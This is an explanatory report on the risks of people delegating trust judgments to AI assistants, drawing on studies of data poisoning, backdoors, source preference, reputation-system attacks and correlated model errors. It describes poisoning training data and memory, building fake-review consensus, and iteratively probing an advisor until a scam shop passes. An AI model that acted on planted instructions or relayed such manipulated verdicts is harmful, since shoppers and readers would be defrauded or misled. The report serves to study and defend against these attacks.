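# Risks of Delegating Trust Judgments to AI Assistants

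## What it means to ask an AI whom to trust

People ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini whether a news site is reliable, whether a specialist knows the subject, or whether a message is a scam. The answer is a trust judgment, a verdict on whether a source or counterpart is reliable enough to believe or deal with. A counterpart is the other party to a deal, such as a seller, a service or an AI agent (software that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision). An assistant is an advisor when it gives trust judgments, whether openly or through what it recommends and cites.

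Long before AI, online marketplaces such as eBay helped strangers decide whom to trust by building reputation systems, which turn reports of past conduct into scores that shoppers learned to interpret. An AI advisor also does the interpreting. It gathers ratings, reviews and web pages, weighs them out of the user's sight and returns a few sentences. That saves a lot of work, but a fraudster who fools the advisor may reach everyone who asks it. How serious this danger is depends on how advisors reach their verdicts and what people do with them.

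### One question, three inputs

A shopper who finds half-price shoes on a site with a familiar British brand name might ask an AI assistant, "Is this online shop genuine?" *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a 2026 warning from the British enforcement body National Trading Standards, describes cloned shops that AI assistants recommended to people searching for the originals. The clones used web addresses close to the real ones, took payment for goods that never arrived and drew hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. Four of the five addresses in the warning imitated the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley.

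OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists what goes into ChatGPT's choice of products, including third-party data and content, the user's context (such as stored memory), and responses the model generates before it looks at any search results. A verdict on the shoe shop can draw on all three.

Language models learn to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and in the process they pick up associations with brands and sites. A month-old clone of an old brand has left no text of its own, but it can benefit from the reputation of the name it copies, which appears in plenty of text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to treat a brand's name and its web address alike as long as the two look similar, and warned that impersonators could exploit this.

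Outsiders can also plant text where developers will collect it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely comments posted on other people's web pages are to reach the training data. They found comment systems on 3.4% of sampled pages. In simulation, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality. An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of success. An attacker who tried every page would still affect about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, an open training collection.

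Graf and colleagues then trained small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on data that included text favoring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models shifted toward the favored company. Much of the shift disappeared after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. The result shows one way commercial assistants could become biased, but they run on far larger models, so it doesn't establish how strong the effect would be in practice.

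National Trading Standards blames poisoned training data for the cloned shops in assistants' answers, citing *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 250 planted documents were enough to give models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger phrase sets off, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. But the backdoor made the models produce gibberish, and the researchers did not train any model to vouch for a shop. The warning also gives no evidence about what any assistant's training data contained. A newly built clone more plausibly gets into an answer through live search.

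According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted search queries, sends them to search providers, and may send narrower ones after reviewing the results. The model then uses the results to write its answer. Someone who wants to influence the answer at this stage needs little more than a web page. A site is eligible to appear in ChatGPT's results if it allows OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages, though OpenAI does not guarantee placement. Merchants can also supply product data directly, and OpenAI states that it does not verify reviews and ratings.

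Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the trade of writing web content so that assistants retrieve, cite or recommend it. Much of it is ordinary marketing, but a fraudster can use the same techniques and add user-generated content, which is text that any account holder can post, such as reviews and forum posts. If the shoe shop's owner writes the shop's "About us" page, three glowing reviews and a forum thread, the assistant may find what looks like agreement among strangers. This is a synthetic consensus, a set of pages that look independent and agree with each other but come from one attacker. It resembles the Sybil attack, in which someone gains influence in a system by creating many false identities.

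**Memory.** According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Memory can change what ChatGPT searches for. If a vegan in San Francisco asks about nearby restaurants, the query may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco." Strangers write some of this material, since an inbox holds sellers' emails and a chat may contain pasted web text. They could therefore plant an instruction or false fact that affects later answers, which is called memory poisoning. The user may have trouble tracing the influence because, although ChatGPT can list the personal material behind a response, OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor.

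How many people corruption affects, and for how long, depends on its route. Bad training data can affect every user of a model until the developer retrains or replaces the model. A deceptive page affects people whose questions retrieve it, and it may soon disappear. A poisoned memory affects one person across many questions, so it reaches many people only if an attacker can plant it in many accounts.

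### Open and hidden verdicts

The shoe shopper asked for a trust judgment directly and will get an explicit one, something like a rating. Specialized tools offer the same service; the security company Norton, for instance, has put its scam detector inside ChatGPT. If the shopper had instead asked where to buy the shoes, the assistant would have named a few shops, and its choice would have implied that each could be trusted. Similarly, a link under a medical answer suggests that the cited page is credible, even if the answer never mentions the publisher's reliability.

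Either kind can amount to an endorsement, which presents a claim, product or source as something the user should accept. In practice, it is not always clear whether an answer endorses something. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away.

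Asking a model which sources it trusts may not reveal which ones it favors in practice. Khan and colleagues tested twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, all older than the assistants now on sale. They asked each model to choose between named news outlets, journals and shopping sites, then showed it pairs of items with the same meaning but different source labels and recorded which it picked. How well the stated ranking matched the actual choices varied widely by model and type of source. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favor news sources with fewer followers on X, but its choices leaned toward those with more. Telling models to ignore the source mostly failed.

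*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) examined the question in live web searches for products, hotels and research papers. It tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash; OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The researchers looked at pairs of results in which one item met one fewer of the user's requirements, and counted the cases where the model selected only one of the two. When the weaker item came from a site the model favored and the better item from a site it avoided, the model chose the weaker item 68% of the time at the median. When the sites were reversed, it chose the weaker item 2% of the time.

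That is a large effect, but not necessarily a mistake. The researchers judged each item by its title and a snippet of text, and a careful human might also accept a slightly worse match from a shop with a good returns policy. The experiment does show that an advisor's judgment about a site can outweigh a stated requirement, and the user may never learn that the advisor made that judgment.

The harm from misplaced trust also depends on whether the verdict concerns a source or a counterpart. Trusting a bad source leaves someone with a false belief that later reading may correct, but trusting a bad counterpart can cost them money immediately. A dishonest seller also has a direct reason to manipulate the advisor. In the shoe question, the shop is the counterpart, the reviews and the shop's own pages are the sources, and an advisor that misjudges the reviews will misjudge the shop.

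### Why checking everything is no answer

Telling people to check for themselves cannot work as a general rule, as the philosopher John Hardwig explained. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) starts from a list of ordinary beliefs for which Hardwig has no evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. A person could investigate one or two of them but not all, because "intellect is too small and life too short." Relying on another's judgment for a belief one cannot or does not check is epistemic dependence, and Hardwig claims it can be perfectly rational.

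In Hardwig's argument, person A has investigated a proposition and has good reasons to believe it. Person B has not investigated it, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig holds that B may then rationally believe the proposition too, even if B could not follow A's evidence. B's reasons are unusual because they concern A's competence and add nothing to the case for the proposition itself. B can ask a third person, C, whether A is competent, but then B is relying on C as well. Someone who refused to rely on others in this way would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred. Scientists also depend on one another like this. Hardwig cites a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

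So the useful question is which dependence is well placed, and Hardwig partly answers it. A chain of authority must end with somebody who has the evidence. Laypeople can expose only the more obvious quacks, but they may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. Bias does less damage among peers, because they can test one another's arguments and will detect it.

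The shoe shop doesn't fit this picture neatly. If the assistant relies on a review by a customer who received the shoes, the chain ends in evidence. If it relies on text the shop's owner wrote, the chain ends with the person whose honesty is in doubt, and the two answers may read exactly alike to the shopper. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google DeepMind paper, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply Hardwig's point to AI and add a worry about scale. Their forecast, which needs testing, is that if most people rely on agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives, the agents may converge on the same ways of weighing evidence while the volume of information outgrows what people can verify.

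### When an advisor becomes a single point of failure

Engineers call a component a single point of failure when its breakdown harms everyone who depends on it because nothing independent catches the error. An advisor fits that description if many people rely on it, they are exposed to the same errors, and no independent check follows. If any of these conditions is missing, the harm is smaller. For example, a bad advisor with twelve users is a small problem, and so is a popular one whose mistakes a bank or browser reliably blocks.

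Reliance is the easiest of the three to observe. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a newsletter from September 2025, estimated that people send ChatGPT around 15 million "scam checks" a month and cited a poll of 1,034 US adults in which 36% had used AI to help spot a scam. These figures cover requests for an explicit verdict and leave out every shop or source that an assistant suggested unasked. They also don't show whether people followed the advice. Measuring overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice that a person could have rejected, requires experiments on users.

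Shared errors are harder to establish. If a thousand shoppers each ask a different friend about a shoe shop, some friends will be fooled and others won't. If they all ask one assistant, they may all be misled in the same way. Switching to a rival assistant helps little if it is wrong about the same cases, which is known as correlated error. There is some reason for concern. Song and colleagues found that for ten of the twelve sites that appeared most often in their searches, no model preferred the site while another avoided it. Khan and colleagues likewise found that strong preferences correlate across models, and suggest overlapping web training data as a possible reason. But the models could also agree because they are all correct. Only tests on sources of known reliability can distinguish shared errors from shared accuracy. Laboratory attacks can also show whether one planted page deceives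 several assistants, and simulated markets let researchers watch errors build up over repeated deals, though the sellers and buyers are invented.

National Trading Standards advises shoppers to look up reviews, company details and the spelling of the web address, or to use a scam checker such as Ask Silver's. Ask Silver describes its checker as AI-powered, but it can still be an independent check because it also draws on data from Britain's financial regulator and on its own records. A check is independent to the extent that it uses different evidence, so a second assistant that retrieves the same fake reviews provides very little independent confirmation.

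Other kinds of evidence bear on all three conditions. Mathematical results can prove that certain manipulations will always succeed against certain designs, but they don't show how often anyone attempts them. The history of rating systems and trust certificates shows what happened over many years when people had a financial reason to cheat, although users of those systems could usually see the score and sometimes the reports behind it. Audits of deployed assistants measure failure rates only for the questions the auditors chose to ask. Incident reports show that a failure reached real people, but they seldom show how many others asked the same question and got a sound answer.

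## Formal results on how reputation systems can be gamed

A reputation system gives strangers a reason to behave well only if the scores it builds from reports affect their future dealings. Loiseau (2016) measures this benefit in the lecture slides *Network Economics* using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose a hundred players are paired at random each round, and each refuses to cooperate with anyone who has cheated them personally. Players then do better by being honest only if they value the next round at least 99% as much as the present one, because a cheat will rarely meet the same victim again. If everyone can see everyone's record, they need to value the next round only 50% as much.

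Collecting honest reports is hard even when nobody is attacking the system. In an example from Loiseau, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%. A website might try to encourage careful reviews by paying reviewers who agree with each other. But a dissatisfied buyer can work out that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied, so falsely writing "satisfied" is more likely to earn the payment than telling the truth. The peer-prediction method instead pays each reviewer according to how well their report predicts another reviewer's, given the known odds. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by being the only one to lie, but everyone always writing "satisfied" is also an equilibrium.

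### The standard attacks

*Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) covers three threats: dishonest feedback, whitewashing (dropping a bad identity and returning under a new name) and Sybil attacks. Dishonest feedback can be false praise for oneself or false blame for a rival. A seller can also build a good reputation honestly and then use it to cheat.

When a reputation score is a simple average, the number of false ratings these attacks need is easy to calculate. A seller with ten ratings averaging 4.0 needs ten false five-star ratings to reach 4.5. In general, raising the average of N ratings from A to T takes N(T − A)/(5 − T) false five-star ratings. A seller with 1,000 ratings would therefore need 1,000 of them for the same increase, which is why sellers buy fake reviews in bulk. False blame takes fewer ratings, and two one-star ratings are enough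 to lower the ten-rating seller's average from 4.0 to 3.5.

A seller's average rating also falls slowly after the seller turns dishonest. After 200 five-star sales, a seller could cheat ten buyers, receive one star from each, and still have an average of 4.8. Counting only recent ratings helps, but the seller can still cheat until the bad reports arrive, and then change names.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

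*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what a community must do when anyone can take a new name for free. In its model, a large group plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Everyone can see the full history of every name, and each round a fixed share of players leaves and new ones arrive. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, and two cheats earn nothing. When only one player cheats, the cheat earns 2 points and the victim loses 1.

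If players must keep their names, the group can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. Free name changes let cheaters escape this punishment, since they can return in the next round under a new name and be treated as newcomers. The group could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offense, but then a single vandal or typing error would end cooperation for everyone.

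Under a sturdier rule, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues," newcomers cooperate while established players cheat them some of the time. This makes a new name worth less than an old one in good standing. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time, and average earnings fall from 1 point to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better when the group is large and players occasionally make mistakes. The average loss is small, but it falls on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. On a site like eBay, the dues might be lower prices for a new seller or slower shipping for a new buyer.

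An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat will keep out poorer honest people. Friedman and Resnick therefore proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary gives each person one pseudonym per community, and encryption prevents the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Members can then distrust anyone without one. This restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes, but everyone has to trust the intermediary not to issue anybody a second pseudonym.

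### Many names at once

A Sybil attacker uses many names at once, unlike a whitewasher, who uses one after another. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examines whether a computer on a network can tell, without a central authority, that two names belong to different machines. The only direct proof is completing a task that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time allowed for one. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest machine can therefore pass as at least 50 machines. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same power and pass as any number of machines.

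Asking accepted members to vouch for new ones does not stop an attacker from acquiring many names. If a network admits any name that ten accepted names vouch for, an attacker who gets ten names accepted can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Even one weak machine can get several names accepted if honest machines test names at different times, because it can present a different name to each group of ten. In a network of 1,000 honest machines, it would end up with 100 names.

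To prevent this, the machines would need nearly equal resources, every machine would have to test every name at the same time, and the number of vouchers required would have to exceed the number of faulty machines. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in a large system. The alternative is an authority that certifies identities, and some systems rely on one implicitly. For example, a network that identifies members by their internet addresses depends on whoever allocates the addresses, and a change in allocation rules can remove its protection. Open registries for AI agents, such as ERC-8004, face the same problem if new identities are cheap.

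### Which scoring rules resist fake identities

A system that can't keep fake identities out might still score members in a way that makes the fakes useless. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied functions that score members based on a network of who trusts whom. A function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on who the members are. They showed that no symmetric function can stop every attacker from using fakes to climb the ranking.

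An attacker can game any symmetric reputation function by building a complete copy of the network out of fake identities, so that every honest member has a double. A symmetric function must give each member and its double the same score, so the attacker's double of the most trusted member ties for first place. Loiseau's slides include a stronger theorem, under which symmetric functions fail even if the attacker can add only one identity. PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by their links, is symmetric and therefore vulnerable.

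A function can do better if it measures trust from a particular member's position. One such method limits how much trust each link can carry and scores a stranger by the maximum flow of trust that can reach them from the member asking. Any trust that reaches the attacker's fake accounts must pass through links that honest members gave the attacker, so no fake can score higher than the attacker could alone. The attacker may still gain rank by cutting off trust that flows through it to a rival. PathRank, which uses the shortest path of trust from the member asking, prevents that as well. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman calls personalization a necessary condition for a Sybil-proof system, so different people must be able to get different scores for the same stranger.

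Capping each identity's score does not cap an attacker's total gain. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) compares the reputation an attacker earns through real work with the total held by all its identities. When reputation is computed by maximum flow, a hundred fake identities may each have a modest score and each use it to obtain favors. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes a protocol that lets honest users deal with one another reliably while limiting the damage each malicious user can do. That limit protects less if one attacker can pose as many users.

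### EigenTrust and its trusted few

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a scoring rule for file-sharing networks, where some peers (member computers) were passing off fake files as real ones. Each peer subtracts its bad downloads from its good downloads for every other peer and counts negative results as zero. It then divides by the total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. This prevents a peer from gaining influence by handing out enormous ratings. The final scores satisfy the equation

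t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **t** is the list of scores, one for each peer, which add up to 1.
- **C** is the table of trust. The entry in row i and column j is the share of peer i's trust that goes to peer j.
- **Cᵀ** is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying it by t adds up the trust each peer receives, weighted by the scores of the peers who give it.
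- **p** is a fixed list that divides 1 equally among a few "pre-trusted" peers and gives everyone else zero.
- **a** is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the total score comes directly from p.

The example network has one pre-trusted peer P, two ordinary honest peers A and B, and two colluders X and Y. P splits its trust equally between A and B, and A splits its trust equally between P and B. B gives 50% of its trust to P, 40% to A and 10% to X, because X once sent it a good file. X and Y give all their trust to each other. The second row of the table below shows the scores when a is 0.2, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

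| Situation | P | A | B | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-trusted peer (a = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| P is pre-trusted (a = 0.2) | 40% | 24% | 26% | 10% |
| P is pre-trusted, but X fools it | 30% | 12% | 13% | 45% |
| P is pre-trusted, but works for X | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

When a is 0, trust flows to the colluders through B and never returns, so they eventually hold all of it. Setting a to 0.2 sends a fifth of the total back to P in every round. P's score is then 0.2 + 0.8 × (½ × 0.242 + ½ × 0.256), or about 0.40. If K is the colluders' combined score and L is the trust that honest peers send them, then K = 0.8(K + L), which gives K = 4L. L is a tenth of B's score, about 0.026, so K is about 0.10.

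The number of colluders does not appear in that equation, so X and Y could add a thousand fake peers and the whole group would still share the same 10%, provided that honest peers gave the group no additional trust. This protects against a Sybil attack, but the protection depends on P. If X also sends P some good files, and P responds by dividing its trust equally among A, B and X, the colluders' share rises to 45%. If P joins the colluders and gives X all its trust, they get 80%, and the honest peers A and B get nothing.

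Kamvar and colleagues recognized this dependence and called the pre-trusted peers "essential." They warned that none should belong to a malicious group and suggested choosing very few, such as the network's designers. A short list is easier to vet, but each peer on it has more influence. They also noted that pre-trusted peers can remain anonymous, which makes them harder to target. In one simulation with 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, fake files fell to around 10% of downloads even when malicious peers, acting independently, made up to 70% of the network. Other simulations let malicious peers collude or earn trust by sharing good files, but the pre-trusted peers stayed honest. The results therefore don't show how the system would perform if an attacker corrupted a pre-trusted peer.

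The rule also disadvantages honest outsiders. Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) object that EigenTrust rewards pre-trusted members and penalizes the rest, and in the example P scores well above A and B although all three are honest. New peers start with zero trust. To give them a chance, Kamvar and colleagues reserved a 10% probability of downloading from a zero-trust peer, which attackers can also exploit. In a simulation with only honest peers, always choosing the highest-scoring peer led one peer to dominate the downloads, and the dominant peer changed from run to run.

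### When the votes are web pages

An advisor that reads ten pages about a shoe shop and repeats what most of them agree on is, in effect, counting votes. Douceur's result applies with little change, because nothing on a web page proves that its author did not write the other nine. Reading only a sample can make manipulation even easier. If an advisor reads ten of a shop's 1,000 reviews and five of those ten are fake five-star reviews, the average it sees can rise from 4.0 to 4.5. The attacker only has to get enough fakes into the search results, without outnumbering the real customers, which is the idea behind synthetic consensus.

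Advisors have one advantage over a symmetric scoring rule, because they don't treat all sites alike. The source preferences that Khan and colleagues and Song and colleagues measured could work somewhat like EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers and keep unknown pages from outranking others just because there are many of them. But nobody vetted the favored sites for this role, and an attacker can identify them by asking the advisor questions and reading its citations. If a favored site is a forum, a fraudster who posts there may benefit from its standing, much as X benefits in the example when P vouches for it.

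Friedman and Resnick's result suggests that an advisor should be wary of a month-old shop, even though this is unfair to honest new businesses. A cloned shop avoids this distrust by looking like an old one. Their model also assumes a complete public record of who did what, which an advisor doesn't have. The advisor may never learn that an order failed to arrive unless a victim writes about it and a later search finds the post, so a dishonest shop might not even need to change its name.

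EigenTrust's guarantee fails for a more basic reason, which is that a web page might change how the model weighs the other pages. The page can contain arguments, invented quotations from an authority, or instructions addressed to the model, whereas a vote in EigenTrust is a number and cannot alter the equation that counts it. The model also does not apply a fixed formula that somebody could prove safe. However, Cheng and Friedman's impossibility result covers only functions of the trust network. A model can also use the text of the pages, and it might detect that ten reviews share the same odd phrasing or look up the shop in a company register. Experiments are needed to show whether it does either reliably.

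Personalization is the hardest protection to carry over. In a personalized system, people start from different trusted members, so an attacker who fools one member harms only the people who rely on that member. Users of a popular advisor are more like peers who all start from the same P. If X fools P, the colluders' share rises for everyone.

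## Formal models of many people relying on one advisor

Suppose 1,000 people each judge whether a new online shop is genuine, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If they err independently, about 10 will be wrong about any given shop, and hardly ever more than 20. If they all rely on one advisor with the same error rate, the average is still 10 per shop, but all 1,000 will be wrong about one shop in 100 and nobody will be wrong about the others.

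Each shopper faces the same 1% risk either way, but the difference matters to a bank that has to refund every victim in the same week. It also affects who can warn others. If a shop fools 10 of 1,000 people, some of the other 990 may post a warning, but if it fools all 1,000, nobody has reason to post one until orders fail to arrive.

A fraudster can deliberately search for the advisor's errors by building a shop, asking the advisor about it, and changing it until the advisor approves. If each version has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 63% after 100 versions and 95% after 300. The fraudster then launches only the version that passed. The advisor still judges 99% of ordinary shops correctly, but it gives the wrong answer to everyone who asks about this one. This method works much less well against 1,000 separate judges, because fooling one is little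 evidence that the shop will fool the others.

### When an attack pays

An attack is profitable on average when

success rate × users reached × gain per victim > cost

Suppose a fraudster spends $5,000 on fake pages and reviews for a shop, 5% of the users reached become victims, and each victim loses $50 to the fraudster. The fraudster then takes in an average of $2.50 per user reached, which covers the $5,000 at 2,000 users and brings in $250,000 at 100,000 users. These figures are invented, and they leave out running costs and the risk of arrest. The users reached are also only those whose questions bring up the shop, who may be a small part of an advisor's audience.

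The 5% could instead be the chance that the whole attack works. The fraudster would then usually lose $5,000 and occasionally rob everybody. The average profit is the same, so the difference matters little to a fraudster who can afford many attempts.

The same inequality implies that an advisor must hold this attack's success rate below 0.01% to make it unprofitable when it reaches a million users, compared with 5% at 2,000 users. Each time the number of users reached doubles, the tolerable success rate halves. Dividing the million users among 500 advisors would bring each advisor back to the break-even point if the fraudster had to spend another $5,000 on each. It would not help if one set of fake pages fooled all 500.

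### Asking several advisors

A cautious user might put the same question to five assistants. How much this helps depends on how often they are wrong about the same cases, and a formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent advisors is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of advisors and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Five advisors with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more advisors at that correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

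The formula's effective number is how many independent advisors would give an average as steady as that of the correlated ones. It assumes that all the advisors' errors vary equally and that every pair has the same correlation. Because it describes averages, it does not show how often a majority vote will be wrong. For example, three advisors might each misjudge 10 shops in 100, with any two of them both misjudging 4. The effective number is 1.8 whichever shops those are. But the majority misjudges 4 shops if every pair shares the same 4, and 12 if each pair shares a different 4, which is worse than trusting any one advisor.

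Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to work out how often all the models in a group fail on the same question. When they all fail, no method of choosing among their answers can find the right one.

### How correlated the errors of real models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the second, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These rates cover only cases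 where both models were wrong, so they cannot be used as ρ in the formula. Developers have also released many newer models since the study.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ across nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and panels of five were equivalent to 1.96. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error profiles would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

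Some of those errors may be differences of opinion, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose. But the effective number was also about 2 on a different test, in which the models picked the better of two responses. All three companies have newer models now.

The correlation was higher still in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models together were about as informative as 1.2 models with independent errors. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecast off in the same direction. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters on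 the prediction site Metaculus and found none, though the test would probably have missed a small effect.

Chen's study included more recent models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though newer releases have since overtaken them. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations. But that is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look just like a shared failure. If the result holds up, the effective number makes a large panel look safer than it is.

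Would it help to pick advisors from different companies? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models with downloadable weights in November 2026. If two advisors each accept a share p of false claims, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

At p = 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared acceptance from about 10% to 8%. Halving each advisor's error rate instead reduces it to about 4%. Researchers measured the higher correlation in models from the same family and the lower one in models from different families, using the models' internal activity rather than their written answers. With one method of reading that activity, pairs from different families accepted slightly fewer of the same false claims than pairs from the same family (8.9% against 9.8%), and with another method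 they accepted slightly more. A user may therefore gain more from a more accurate second advisor than from one in a different family.

Agreement between advisors can also mislead, because a unanimous panel looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Five independent advisors who are each right 90% of the time would disagree on 41% of shops. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that with 20 such advisors the majority is almost certain to be right, yet the user will see at least two dissenters 61% of the time. A user who never sees any dissent should suspect that the questions are easy or that the advisors are not independent.

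None of these studies asked models to judge shops, and none included an attacker. An attacker would look for cases where the models fail together, so correlations measured on ordinary questions may understate the danger.

### When the crowd follows the advisor

Other users' reviews don't provide a check on the advisor if the reviewers consulted it first. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models people who judge a news story one after another. Each person has a private impression of the story and sees the same AI label and the judgments of earlier users.

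Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and each user's private impression is right 70% of the time. The AI labels a story "true," but the first user's impression is that it is false. The label favors "true" by 4 to 1 and the impression favors "false" by 7 to 3, so together they favor "true" by 12 to 7, and the first user sensibly posts "true." The first user would have posted this whatever their impression was, so the second user learns nothing from the post and follows the label for the same reason. After 1,000 posts, the apparent consensus contains no more evidence than the label and is wrong 20% of the time. A majority vote on the 1,000 private impressions would almost certainly have been right.

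In the model, users follow the AI over their own private evidence whenever it is at least as accurate as a single user. A more accurate AI misleads the crowd less often, but users still have no way to correct it when it is wrong. Real people are less consistent than the model's users. When Lu and colleagues fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment, the average user gave the AI less weight than their own impression, and only a minority followed the AI outright. In simulations, showing different AI signals to different users kept more of their private evidence available to the group.

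The trap is worse when people rely on the advisor to judge sources of information than when they rely on it to judge trading partners. A buyer whose shoes never arrive has new evidence about the seller, whatever the advisor said, but the reader of a false news story may never get evidence that it was false.

### Why a better advisor can lower the quality of decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an attacker or sudden failure. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

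A small case shows the problem. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to whoever hires them. A private evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under a standard model of ranking errors, one firm can expect to hire a candidate of the following value:

| | Other firm ranks privately | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm ranks privately** | 1.241 | 1.229 |
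| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, they get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 they would get if both ranked privately. The firm that hires second must take the next candidate from the same ranking, which may already have been wrong about the first, whereas its own evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under fairly general conditions, for any level of private accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would do better if both ranked privately.

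The loss in this example is under half a percent, and an accurate enough algorithm removes it. The model also depends on scarcity, since two firms cannot hire the same person. It could apply to patients who ask an advisor to recommend a specialist when appointments are scarce, but not to shoppers who ask whether a shop is genuine, because one shopper's purchase rarely prevents another's.

### The case for sharing an advisor

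If people judging for themselves are wrong about 5% of shops, an advisor that is wrong about 1% cuts the average number of victims per 1,000 people from 50 to 10. That reduction may be worth an occasional disaster. People's own judgments are also not fully independent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that human judges share biases too, such as hiring managers' tendency to overrate attractive candidates. Raghavan helped build the 2021 model, but he and Hedden conclude that a shared algorithm is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

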